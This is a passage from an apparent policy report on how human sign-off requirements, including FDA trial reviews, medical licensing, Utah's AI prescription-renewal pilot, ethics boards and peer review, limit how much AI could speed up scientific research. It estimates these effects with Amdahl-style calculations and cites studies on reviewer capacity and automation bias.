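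SURPASS keeps the final FDA approval but would probably change the timing of some earlier decisions, because a trial without phases needs rules set in advance for when to raise the dose or add patients. The FDA and the ethics board could review those rules once, at the start, instead of reviewing a new protocol for each phase, but they would then have to judge the plan before seeing most of the data it depends on.

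### Where critics see the delay

Chew and Hauke point out in *Beyond The IND Clock* that the FDA's review of the IND is rarely what holds sponsors up. They attribute the delay to the steps between a finished application and the first dose, especially contracting with hospitals and preparing each site. The US National Cancer Institute recommends opening a site within 90 days, but HHS cites data showing that it can take well over 160. Each hospital negotiates its own budget and contract, which can take from a couple of weeks to several months.

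According to HHS figures, a trial can take about 800 days to get from the request for an advisory meeting to its first patient. Even if the pilot removed the whole 30-day review, it would shorten that time by less than 4%. Starting the contracts and the ethics review earlier could save several months. The FDA seems to agree, since the pilot will also test whether these steps can run in parallel.

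Harding recalls that running them in parallel was common until a decade or two ago, and that some trials gave the first dose within days of clearance. The first dose now comes at least one to two months after clearance, and often more than six. Companies can go back to the old practice without anyone's permission, but they need ethics boards and hospitals willing to work on a trial that the FDA might still stop. AI could draft and compare contracts under existing rules, and a project ARPA-H announced alongside SURPASS will use it to speed up site preparation.

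Critics also fear that the outside institutions will add a review instead of replacing one. The FDA received more than 200 comments. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Pharmaceutical groups raise questions about FDA's expedited IND pilot* that the biotechnology industry's main concern is that FDA staff may have to read both the institution's advice and the data behind it. The MRCT Center wants the FDA to measure the time from a sponsor's first contact with an institution to the first dose. If the FDA counted only from when the IND was submitted, the pilot could look fast because it had moved the work to an earlier stage.

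Others worry about safety and liability. The FDA expects sponsors to pay the institutions directly after the pilot. The National Center for Health Research's *Expedited Investigational New Drug (IND) Pilot Program* calls this an inherent conflict of interest, because an institution that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The Center also wants the FDA to receive the institutions' advice unedited. An article in Clinical Leader (2026) raises the question of what liability an institution would bear if its advice were badly wrong. The sponsor still owns the application and the FDA still makes the decision, so an institution could influence both without being accountable to patients for the result.

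### Australia and China

Australia lets most early trials begin without a review by its drug regulator. An ethics committee assesses both the ethics and the science, and the sponsor then notifies the regulator. A trial can start less than 70 days after the final protocol is ready, according to HHS.

This system skips government review and gives the ethics committee more responsibility. It depends on committees having enough expertise to judge laboratory and animal data. The Reagan-Udall Foundation says Australia's well-staffed commercial committees have that expertise. One private nonprofit, Bellberry, does about 40% of the country's ethics reviews. Harding notes two drawbacks: standards vary between committees, and sponsors have no formal way to get a committee's advice before they apply.

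Australia also addresses the delay that Chew and Hauke consider most important. According to Harding, all trial sites there must use a standard contract that is essentially non-negotiable. The United States could adopt the same rule without changing any requirement for human approval.

Participants at the foundation's meeting recommended a notification route for phase 1 trials in the United States. Harding proposes a compromise in which qualified institutions would review INDs under FDA standards, perhaps with a quick confirmation by the agency. Either change would go further than the pilot, which keeps the FDA's full review. Either might save more by reducing the data required than by ending the 30-day wait, since Australian committees accept a smaller data package than the FDA does.

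China's regulator has a longer review period than the FDA at this stage. Under reforms from 2018, a trial may go ahead if the regulator raises no objection within 60 working days, or about 12 weeks. In September 2025 it added a 30-working-day route for some innovative drugs, which is still longer than the FDA's 30 calendar days. HHS says that Chinese applicants must commit to starting the trial within 12 weeks of submission. The ordinary review can take that long, so the commitment makes sense only for the faster route.

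China saves most of its time before and after the review. Getting from early discovery to an IND takes 50% to 70% less time there than in the rest of the world, according to McKinsey figures cited by the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The reasons include a dense network of contract research firms, government support and a large pool of skilled workers. Mikhail, the director of the FDA's biologics center, writes in *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* that Phase 1 trials take nine months in China but may take up to two years in the United States. For some new treatments, such as cell and gene therapies, China also lets researchers start their own trials under looser rules. HHS warns that this weakens oversight and quality control.

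### AI inside the FDA

The FDA gave its staff a generative AI tool called Elsa in June 2025, for tasks such as summarizing side effects and speeding up protocol reviews. In December 2025 it added AI agents that can handle multi-step tasks and are optional for staff. Some employees told reporters in 2025 that Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist, though models have improved much since then.

The agency has meanwhile lost about 20% of its workforce. Its leaders say AI and centralizing some functions will let it do more with fewer resources, according to the Reagan-Udall Foundation. China has instead expanded its staff of drug reviewers, from 200 in 2017 to 1,300 in 2024.

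AI has not replaced the officials who sign drug approvals. The law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs, and the secretary delegates it to the FDA. Usually the director of a review division signs the approval letter, or a more senior director does if the drug has a new active ingredient. The statute also defines substantial evidence by what qualified experts could fairly conclude from it, so Congress would probably have to change the law before a machine could decide alone whether to approve a drug.

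FDA leadership also affects how much the reviewers' judgment counts. Endpoints News' *Acting FDA commissioner pledges to prevent political interference in rare disease meeting* reports that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, told patient groups he would differ from his predecessor, particularly by listening to career staff on new drugs.

AI could still shorten the final review, the longest wait for sign-off in the process. Cutting it from the usual 12 months to two would shorten the 12-year path by about 7%. The FDA has already tried to review selected companies' applications that quickly, through a voucher program it began in 2025 with a target of one to two months. That speed depends partly on how many applications get priority, since the same senior reviewers can't put all of them first.

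The FDA is also testing whether reviewers can follow a trial while it runs. In a pilot program, AstraZeneca is reporting signals from a lymphoma study in real time, and Amgen has set up a similar study in lung cancer. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reviewers can assess safety problems without waiting for the company to gather and submit the data. This could shorten the months of analysis and paperwork after a trial. For nintedanib, that stage took longer than the FDA's review.

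## Work reserved for licensed professionals

A doctor who treats patients in a trial needs a state license, just as she would in an ordinary clinic. The licensing law defines what counts as practicing medicine, such as diagnosing and treating disease, and makes it an offense to do so without a license. It also creates a board, usually made up mostly of doctors, that decides who gets a license and can suspend or revoke it.

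The law firm Quarles points out in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* that most state medical and pharmacy laws assume the license-holder is human. An AI system would fail the usual licensing requirements anyway, because it has no medical degree and has not completed a hospital residency.

A license covers everything its holder does within the profession, whereas an ethics board approves each project separately. A team that already has a doctor therefore doesn't have to wait for licensing approval when it starts a new project. But training a doctor in the United States usually takes eleven or more years of college, medical school and residency, so if AI doubles the number of drugs ready for testing, the supply of doctors can't double at the same time.

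### Where research needs a license-holder

Researchers need a doctor or another clinician with the right license to examine patients, take biopsies or prescribe. They generally don't need one to study medical data. An AI system can read 10,000 lung scans for a study without practicing medicine, provided nobody uses its readings to treat the patients.

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a US law from 1988, require a laboratory to have federal certification if it reports results about individual people for use in their care. A research laboratory that reports no such results is exempt. Suppose a team sequences the genomes of 10,000 volunteers and finds that 300 of them carry a variant that raises their risk of cancer. The team can publish the overall findings without certification, but it would normally have a certified laboratory repeat the test before telling those 300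 people.

For complex tests such as sequencing, the director of a certified laboratory must be a doctor with suitable training or experience, or a scientist with a relevant doctorate and board certification. One person can direct at most five laboratories, and since the end of 2024 directors have had to visit each one at least twice a year. The director doesn't have to sign each result, and many laboratories already let software release results that fall within limits the director has approved. One qualified person can therefore be responsible for thousands of tests a day.

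In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies recommended letting research laboratories without CLIA certification return some results to participants, if the laboratories met a quality standard designed for research. This would help participants more than it would speed up discovery, because the scientists already have the data.

A research facility covered by the Animal Welfare Act must have an attending veterinarian with authority over the animals' care. The scientist must consult the veterinarian when planning a painful procedure, but someone other than the veterinarian can check on the animals each day and report problems. Cameras and AI could do much of this monitoring. The act doesn't cover rats and mice bred for research, though federal funders impose their own rules on the use of these animals. Many states exempt research from their veterinary licensing laws, which lets a trained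 biologist operate on a mouse.

A licensed engineer must seal the plans for many buildings, bridges and public works. The engineer who seals a plan must have been in "responsible charge" of it, meaning that she directly controlled and personally supervised the work. AI can produce the drawings and calculations, but an engineer can't lawfully seal a finished design that she had no part in supervising. This is stricter than the ICMJE's rule for a paper's final approval, which an author can give at the end. A physicist will need such an engineer for a new laboratory building, but usually not for the instrument he puts in it.

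### Most research needs no license

Mathematicians, programmers, chemists and most biologists can work without a professional license, and licensing law does not stop an AI system from doing the same work. Licensing laws mostly cover services to patients, clients or the public, which a scientist testing a hypothesis does not provide. The scientist may still need separate permission to use certain materials, such as controlled drugs or radioactive isotopes.

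Many states don't require a license for engineers who work for a manufacturer on its own products. This rule, called the industrial exemption, leaves a large gap in engineering licensure. A company can develop a new inhaler, battery or jet engine without a licensed engineer, though other regulators may have to approve the product. The exemption generally doesn't cover engineers who sell their services to the public, and its limits vary by state.

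A university group developing a drug to block a protein in the lungs needs no licensed professional until it tests the drug on animals, which involves a veterinarian, and later on people, which involves doctors. An AI-run laboratory could do all the earlier work, and AI can most easily increase the number of experiments at that stage.

### How Utah let AI renew prescriptions

Utah is running the clearest test so far of what happens when a state relaxes one of these laws. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic, an AI chatbot, to renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. A renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

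An agency normally can't waive a statute, but in Utah another statute allows it. Utah Code (2024) lets a company use AI despite a law that might impede that use, under a "regulatory mitigation agreement". The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the terms, and the agency that regulates the profession must also agree. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract with Doctronic. It dates from October 2025 and had a 12-month term that could be extended.

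The chatbot has no license from Utah, but in the contract the state's licensing division promises not to punish Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI authorizes a renewal. The division makes a similar promise to the doctors named on the renewals, as long as they serve only as the named prescriber and don't deal with the patient directly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that every order carries a licensed physician's name. It also says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with a promise not to enforce some of them.

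Utah has kept the human signature but reduced what the signer must do. In the later phases, a doctor's name can go on a prescription renewal she hasn't seen, under a protocol that doctors have approved. This closely resembles how a laboratory director answers for automated test results. If she has little control over the system, she could also become a "liability sponge" who absorbs legal responsibility for its errors.

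#### Which drugs, and how many checks

The original list had about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, blood pressure tablets and birth control pills. It left out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it also left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is doubtful because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which the same memo gives as an example of a drug for which recent kidney tests matter.

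The contract set out three phases of checking:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later lengthened the first phase. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the Office's approval before it can move to the next phase. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the contract's drug list, doctors will check about 2,250 renewals in advance.

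The change matters because 250 cases are too few to rule out a rare danger. If doctors found no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%. After 2,250 renewals with no serious errors, that upper limit would fall to about 0.13%. But this figure pools all the drugs, so a problem with one blood thinner could still go unnoticed among thousands of safe renewals for other conditions.

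#### What doctors objected to

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the program from news reports when it launched. The board (2026) asked for the program's immediate suspension, warning that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill at that stage. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported in July that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the program was a doctor. The Office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

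The state's best defense is that clinicians often give ordinary renewals little attention. The memo describes covering clinicians who work through a queue of requests and do only a limited review of each patient's recent tests. Pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can also give an emergency refill based on the dispensing record. The Office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness.

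Critics wanted Doctronic to see a patient's full health record before renewing a prescription. The Office recommended a weaker rule, under which the company must suggest that the patient share the record or have a free video appointment, but the patient can decline both. It reasoned that a strict rule would exclude many of the people the program is meant to help. By one estimate in the memo, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

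The Office asked for extra precautions with some drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, Doctronic should ask about bleeding and recent surgery and pass any worrying answer to a doctor. The patient should also see a doctor after about 90 days. The state removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, from the list.

#### Who is liable

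The state's promise covers only its own licensing penalties, so an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic's terms of service nevertheless disclaimed liability for medical malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office objected to both provisions. It now prohibits companies in the program from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and requires them to self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers AI.

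Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that the courts haven't settled whether the company would bear the same responsibility in a lawsuit as a doctor who signs. Few patients have brought such lawsuits.

#### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

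- The AI recommended renewal in 72 cases. The first doctor agreed in about 66 of them, and a second doctor accepted about four more. In the remaining two, neither doctor was satisfied.
- The AI declined to renew in 28 cases and passed them to a doctor. The doctors thought it had been too cautious in about nine of these.

These figures come from Doctronic's own doctors and a small sample. The second review is also biased in the system's favor, because the second doctor looked only at cases where the first had asked for more information. A fairer test would have included some of the renewals that the first doctor approved. The state has started an independent evaluation.

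After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers who tried to break the system had found possible weaknesses. In July, half a year after the law was loosened, doctors were still approving every prescription renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

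If the AI begins to act alone and keeps referring 28 in 100 requests to doctors, the same doctors could handle about three and a half times as many requests. The gain would be smaller if the difficult cases take longer or the later checks take much time.

Utah is expanding the program before those results are in. A second company, Legion, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs only, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. In October 2026 the state let a third, Nolla Health, issue first prescriptions for acne creams and gels, which requires the AI to also diagnose the patient. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a doctor must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, after which the AI can prescribe for another 500 with a doctor reviewing its decisions daily. The state's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which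 two doctors approve each prescription.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, mentions about 40 more proposals and raises the idea of licensing AI somewhat like a physician. The FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the licensing division would police it afterwards. Such a license could control which systems practice, but each system would still need a company or person behind it who could be made to pay.

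### Federal law and the therapy bans

A state can relax only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that it is unresolved whether the software in Nolla's program is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, and whether federal law lets anything but a licensed human prescribe. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. That helps Doctronic for now, but a later commissioner could disagree.

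H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized the technology. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Schweikert's similar bill in the previous Congress failed.

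Some states, by contrast, have restricted AI in psychotherapy. An Illinois law in force since August 2025 reserves therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and, with conditions, for support such as keeping notes, but they can't let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. Since July 2025, Nevada has barred companies from offering AI that they present as able to provide mental health care. A 2025 Utah law allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and limit how they use personal information.

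The Illinois law could affect research. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz and colleagues tested a therapy chatbot in a trial of about 200 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Symptoms improved more in the group that used the chatbot than in the control group. The law exempts religious counseling, peer support and self-help materials, but has no explicit exemption for research, so a team that wanted to run a similar trial in Illinois would need a lawyer's advice on whether it was offering therapy. If the law discourages such trials, it will be harder to find out whether its ban is still needed.

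### Public safety or protected incomes?

Licensing is meant to protect patients, who can't easily judge a doctor's competence and may die if treated by a bad one. Some historical evidence supports it. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied American states and cities that began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, and found that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

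Many economists stress that license-holders also gain when the law keeps out competitors. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not automatically immune from antitrust law. The 2015 White House report *Occupational Licensing* reviewed research on stricter licensing across many jobs and found higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but better quality in only two of 12.

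Evidence on who may prescribe is more relevant to AI, and it is mixed. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier et al., 2016) compared states that let nurse practitioners work more independently with states that restricted them. The restrictions raised the price of a child's routine checkup by 3% to 16% and had no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Those are crude measures of a checkup's quality, since very few healthy children die whoever examines them.

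In *The Productivity of Professions*, Chan and Chen (2022) compared nurse practitioners with doctors in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner had 20% more preventable hospital stays over the next month. But a randomly chosen nurse practitioner was better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. The doctors' extra training seems to have helped on average, but a license was a poor guide to an individual's skill.

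Regulators rely on credentials partly because they can't test each doctor on thousands of cases. They can test an AI system that way, and every copy will have the same skills. This makes the case for requiring a human license weaker for AI than it was for nurse practitioners, provided the tests measure patients' health as well as agreement with doctors. The copies will also share the same faults, so a flawed model could harm patients in every clinic that uses it, not just one doctor's patients.

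Both arguments change when the patient is in a trial. Doctronic's task is fairly easy to check because the drugs are familiar and doctors have written guidelines for them. In the first human trial of a new molecule, nobody yet knows which side effects to look for, so agreement with existing guidelines is weak evidence that an AI can keep participants safe. A shared fault could also distort the trial's result. If the same model examined patients at all thirty hospitals in a trial and missed the same side effect at each, the drug would look safer than it was.

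Participants in a clinical trial have protections that ordinary patients lack, including an ethics board and a sponsor that must track harmful events. A trial is therefore a reasonable place to test AI on routine clinical tasks, such as checking whether a volunteer meets the entry criteria, while a doctor keeps control of the doses.

The economists' argument that licensing raises prices matters less for research. Suppose a trial has 500 patients, each of whom needs eight half-hour visits with a doctor who costs $250 an hour. The doctors' time would cost $500,000, in a trial that may well cost more than $10 million. If licensing adds 10% to what doctors charge, removing it would save about $45,000. The shortage of doctors could matter more, since a hospital whose doctors have no free hours can't join the trial at any ordinary price. Letting nurse practitioners or supervised AI handle the simpler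 visits would free some of the doctors' time.

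## How much the requirements hold back research output

Doctors' fees are a small share of a trial's cost, and the ethics board's review is a small share of its duration. These shares are small partly because everything else in research is slow and expensive. AI may make the rest faster and cheaper, which would increase both shares.

### A three-year project with and without sign-off

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate how long a project would take with AI by splitting its time into two parts:

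Total time = (compressible time ÷ speed-up) + fixed time

AI can shorten only some of the time a research project takes, and the remaining time limits how much faster the whole project can go. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can use extra processors.

Hebenstreit and colleagues give the example of a 36-month biomedical project, about the length of a PhD. It involves 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, designing experiments and analyzing data, and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are fixed because processes such as cell growth can't be sped up. For highly advanced future AI, they assume that cognitive work becomes 100 times faster and the other nine laboratory months 25 times faster. The project then takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a tenfold gain.

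Hebenstreit and colleagues based these speed-ups on the upper range of 20 figures from 16 publications, many of which timed a single task under favorable conditions. They also class ethics approval and publication as cognitive work instead of allowing for sign-off separately, so the tenfold gain in their example assumes that ethics boards, reviewers and editors become a hundred times faster too.

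Suppose instead that 5 of the 24 cognitive months are spent waiting for approvals that AI can't shorten, roughly one month for an ethics board and four for peer review. The project then takes:

19/100 + 5 + (9/25 + 3) = 8.55 months

The gain falls from 10 times to 4.2 times. With only one month of fixed sign-off, the project takes 4.59 months and the gain is about 7.8 times. The table also covers AI that doubles the speed of other work, which was the researchers' 2025 estimate for the systems of the time, and AI that does all of that work instantly.

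| Fixed sign-off | Other work twice as fast | Other work 100 or 25 times as fast | Other work instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5 months (1.8 times) | 3.6 months (10 times) | 3 months (12 times) |
| 1 month | 20 months (1.8 times) | 4.6 months (7.8 times) | 4 months (9 times) |
| 5 months | 22 months (1.6 times) | 8.55 months (4.2 times) | 8 months (4.5 times) |

With the weaker AI, five months of sign-off lengthen the project by 2.5 months, a delay few people would notice in a PhD. With the stronger AI, those five months take up more than half of the project, so further improvements in AI hardly help. Even infinitely fast AI would raise the gain only from 4.2 to 4.5.

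### What eight researchers remembered

The five months are an assumption, but Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked the eight researchers in their survey how long each stage had taken in a project they had published in a leading journal. The projects averaged 72 months, twice as long as the example. Ethics approval and permits ranked among the least time-consuming tasks, along with reviewing the literature. The eight answers average 2.3 months for ethics approval and permits, or 3% of the project, and two of the researchers reported no time. Publication averaged 13.6 months, or 19%, and ranged from one month to 28.

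These averages can go into the same formula, if a quarter of the laboratory time is biologically fixed as it was in the example:

- With no fixed sign-off, the 72 months shrink to about 6, a gain of 12 times.
- If only ethics approval stays fixed, they shrink to about 8, a gain of almost 9 times.
- If publication stays fixed too, they shrink to about 22, a gain of 3.3 times.

Journals therefore delay these projects far more than ethics boards do. The last figure is too pessimistic, because the publication stage includes authors' revisions and extra analyses, which AI can speed up. The averages also come from only eight projects, recalled from memory, and leading journals probably demand more revisions than ordinary ones.

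The eight also disagreed about the future. Three rated the need for human accountability a crucial limit on acceleration, while three rated it minor or insignificant. Three thought publication could plausibly become a hundred times faster and two thought it could speed up even more, but one wrote that the speed of peer review "cannot be changed".

### Many projects at once, or one after another

A group can make up for a long wait by running more projects at once:

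Projects finished per year = projects under way × 12 ÷ months per project

A group with ten projects under way finishes 33 a year if each takes 3.6 months, but only 14 if each takes 8.55 months. To finish 33 a year at the slower pace, it needs about 24 projects under way. The extra projects are mostly waiting in someone's queue and need little attention, although they may tie up money, freezer space or animals.

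Research that proceeds in successive rounds loses much more. A decade holds about 14 rounds of 8.55 months with sign-off, 33 rounds of 3.6 months without it, and three of today's 36-month projects. A treatment that needed 20 successive rounds to develop would take 14 years with sign-off and six without.

A team needs the ethics board's approval before it can start a round of research, but it can start the next round without waiting for a journal to accept the last one. It knows its own results on the day it finishes the analysis, and other groups can work from a preprint. If the month of ethics review is the only wait between rounds, each round takes 4.59 months and a team can complete 26 in a decade. Peer review slows the sequence mainly when a funder or another laboratory won't act on unreviewed work.

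### The ceiling set by checking time

Checking time limits output even when projects run in parallel. The most that a group can sign off in a year is:

Maximum output = signers × hours each has for checking ÷ hours per sign-off

A scientist who can spend 200 hours a year, or five working weeks, checking papers that AI has produced in her name can sign 10 papers if a proper check takes 20 hours, or 100 if it takes two. If she publishes two papers a year now, her output can rise to at most 5 times its current level in the first case and 50 times in the second. Ten such scientists could count as at most 50 or 500 effective researchers, however many AI agents they ran.

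Scientists could sign more papers if they reorganized their time. If she did nothing but check papers for 1,800 hours a year, she could sign 90 at 20 hours each. AI already frees some time. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. Over a 45-week year, that is more than 300 hours, which would more than double her 200 hours of checking. But scientists currently spend most of the saved time on more research, which creates more to check.

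How co-authors divide the checking matters just as much. Five authors who each have 200 hours a year for checking can together sign 50 papers if each checks a fifth of every paper, but only 10 if each must check the whole paper. A journal that enforced every author's responsibility for the whole paper would therefore reduce the output of large teams more than that of solo authors.

### Seventeen weeks for six hours of work

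The 17-week figure for peer review comes from *Duration and quality of the peer review process* (Huisman and Smits, 2017), an analysis of 3,500 reports that authors submitted to a website between 2013 and 2016. It is the average time accepted papers spent with the journal, excluding the time authors spent revising. The average was 12 weeks in medicine and 25 in economics and business. The authors who reported weren't a representative sample, but the differences between fields are large.

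*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) uses an average of six hours per review, based on surveys of reviewers' own estimates. Two rounds would take each reviewer at most 12 hours, and reviewers work in parallel. The paper spends 17 weeks with the journal, or 680 working hours, so reviewing fills less than 2% of that time.

Reviewers account for only part of the wait for a journal's decision. Huisman and Smits found that journals took 12 days on average to reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, and 17% of these rejections took more than four weeks, although reading the abstract is often enough to decide. *Behind the Scenes at Investigative Ophthalmology & Visual Science* reports that authors at that eye-research journal waited 41 days on average for a first decision in 2024, although reviewers in the preceding years had returned their reports in about 16. Submissions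 had grown 26% since 2021, while the average wait had grown by only three days.

Journals can shorten the wait for a response even if reviewers read no faster. They can decide sooner which papers to reject, use software to find reviewers, or pay reviewers for prompt reports. Huisman and Smits describe a study in which payment cut the median time to a first response from 90 days to 70. These measures don't reduce the hours reviewers must spend.

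Reviewers' time limits the output of science as a whole. Aczel and colleagues estimate that reviewers wrote 21.8 million reviews in 2020, which took over 130 million hours, or about 28 hours for each published article. A typical reviewer writes 4.73 reviews a year, which also takes about 28 hours. If the number of papers grew tenfold and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each reviewer would have to spend seven working weeks a year on reviews. Fifty-fold growth, the upper limit for the scientist who checks each paper in two hours, would take most of every reviewer's year. Reviewers would probably run out of time well before careful authors did.

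Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, expects AI to end up reviewing what AI has written, because AI produces text faster than people can read it. The evidence so far supports a smaller step, replacing one human reviewer with an AI. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 82% were correct. Replacing one human reviewer hardly narrowed the range of criticisms. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only 46% of the specific criticisms that a human panel made, and its members repeated one another far more than people do.

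If a journal that uses three reviewers per paper replaced one with AI, each paper would take a third fewer human reviewing hours, and the journal could handle 50% more papers with the same total hours. Replacing two would triple its capacity. Both increases are much smaller than a factor of 50, which would require people to stop reading most papers or to read them much less carefully.

### What reviewers do when there is too much to check

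The ceiling applies if the hours per sign-off stay the same, but signers can spend less time on each item when work piles up. Software companies faced this problem before most journals because AI already writes much of their code.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for output to double with AI. Colleagues there normally review a code change before it becomes part of the product. From early 2025 to April 2026 the number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people who reviewed them rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes at the start, the company's percentages imply roughly this:

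| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments grew by two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer wrote about three a month before and after. The number of reviewers still limited careful review, but it didn't limit output, because people approved more changes without comment and let others through unread. Automated reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end, up from 19%. An approval without comment isn't always careless, since a good change may not need one.

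Quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers later undid a slightly smaller share of changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss defects that surface slowly. They also found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, so developers waited somewhat longer, in addition to getting less thorough reviews.

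The company could let 99 changes through unread, but under a sign-off rule for research, those 99 would have to wait for review or get a quick signature. A quick signature is much less work for the signer, so it seems more likely unless someone audits the checks. Mistakes in research can also be harder to reverse than mistakes in code, particularly once a patient has taken a drug.

Studies of people who approve automated advice give more reason for concern. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestions were right, but only about 20% when they were wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The researchers had planted the wrong suggestions, so the results show how people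 react to bad advice, not how often AI gives it. Experience helped, but qualified radiologists still often approved the wrong answer with the scan in front of them.

People are better at resisting the influence of an AI draft when they have time and care about the result. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment in which climate scientists wrote an assessment with an AI assistant. All of them said that AI had at least doubled their speed, and none fully trusted it. About 31% felt that its draft had anchored their thinking, while 23% disagreed. They nevertheless wrote most of the final report themselves. But they had only one document to get right, and an author with 100 papers a year would have to split the same attention among all of them.

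Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied the messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. They may have checked some of the other answers outside the chat. The pattern suggests that scientists choose fairly sensibly what to check while the volume is still manageable.

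### When a check adds to output

A lower count of papers can still mean more useful research, because a false result wastes the time of everyone who builds on it. Ignoring sound work that a reviewer wrongly blocks, a check pays for itself when:

Hours per check < chance of stopping a bad result × hours that the bad result would waste

Suppose one in five AI-written papers has a serious error that a careful reader would find, and other laboratories would spend 1,000 hours trying to build on each flawed paper. A check then saves 200 hours on average, so a 20-hour check saves ten times as many hours as it takes. If only one paper in 200 has such an error and the work building on it takes 100 hours, a check saves half an hour on average, so even a two-hour check takes more time than it saves.

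The same reasoning applies to the scientist with 200 hours. She can spend 20 hours on each of 10 papers, or two hours on each of 100. If 95% of her papers are sound at the slower pace and only 70% at the faster one, she signs either nine or ten sound papers, or 70 sound papers and 30 wrong ones. The faster pace gives her field about 60 more sound papers, but readers can't tell which of the 100 are sound. At 1,000 hours each, the 30 wrong papers would waste 30,000 hours, or almost 17 working years.

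AI somewhat weakens the argument that careful sign-off prevents wasted follow-up work. If AI agents do the follow-up, they may expose a false result in an afternoon at little cost. The argument is strongest where follow-up uses resources that AI can't make plentiful, such as patients, animals or months of laboratory time.

Much existing sign-off may cost time without stopping much bad work. Lovén cites a case in which researchers tested the articles with open-data badges in one journal issue and could fully reproduce only one in fourteen. Human authors had also signed the NeurIPS papers that contained invented references. At the software company, thinner review had no measurable effect on how often developers undid changes, which suggests either that the extra human comments had caught few serious errors or that automated review caught them instead. Making sign-off more effective could mean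 spending more hours on fewer papers.

### Which fields have most to lose

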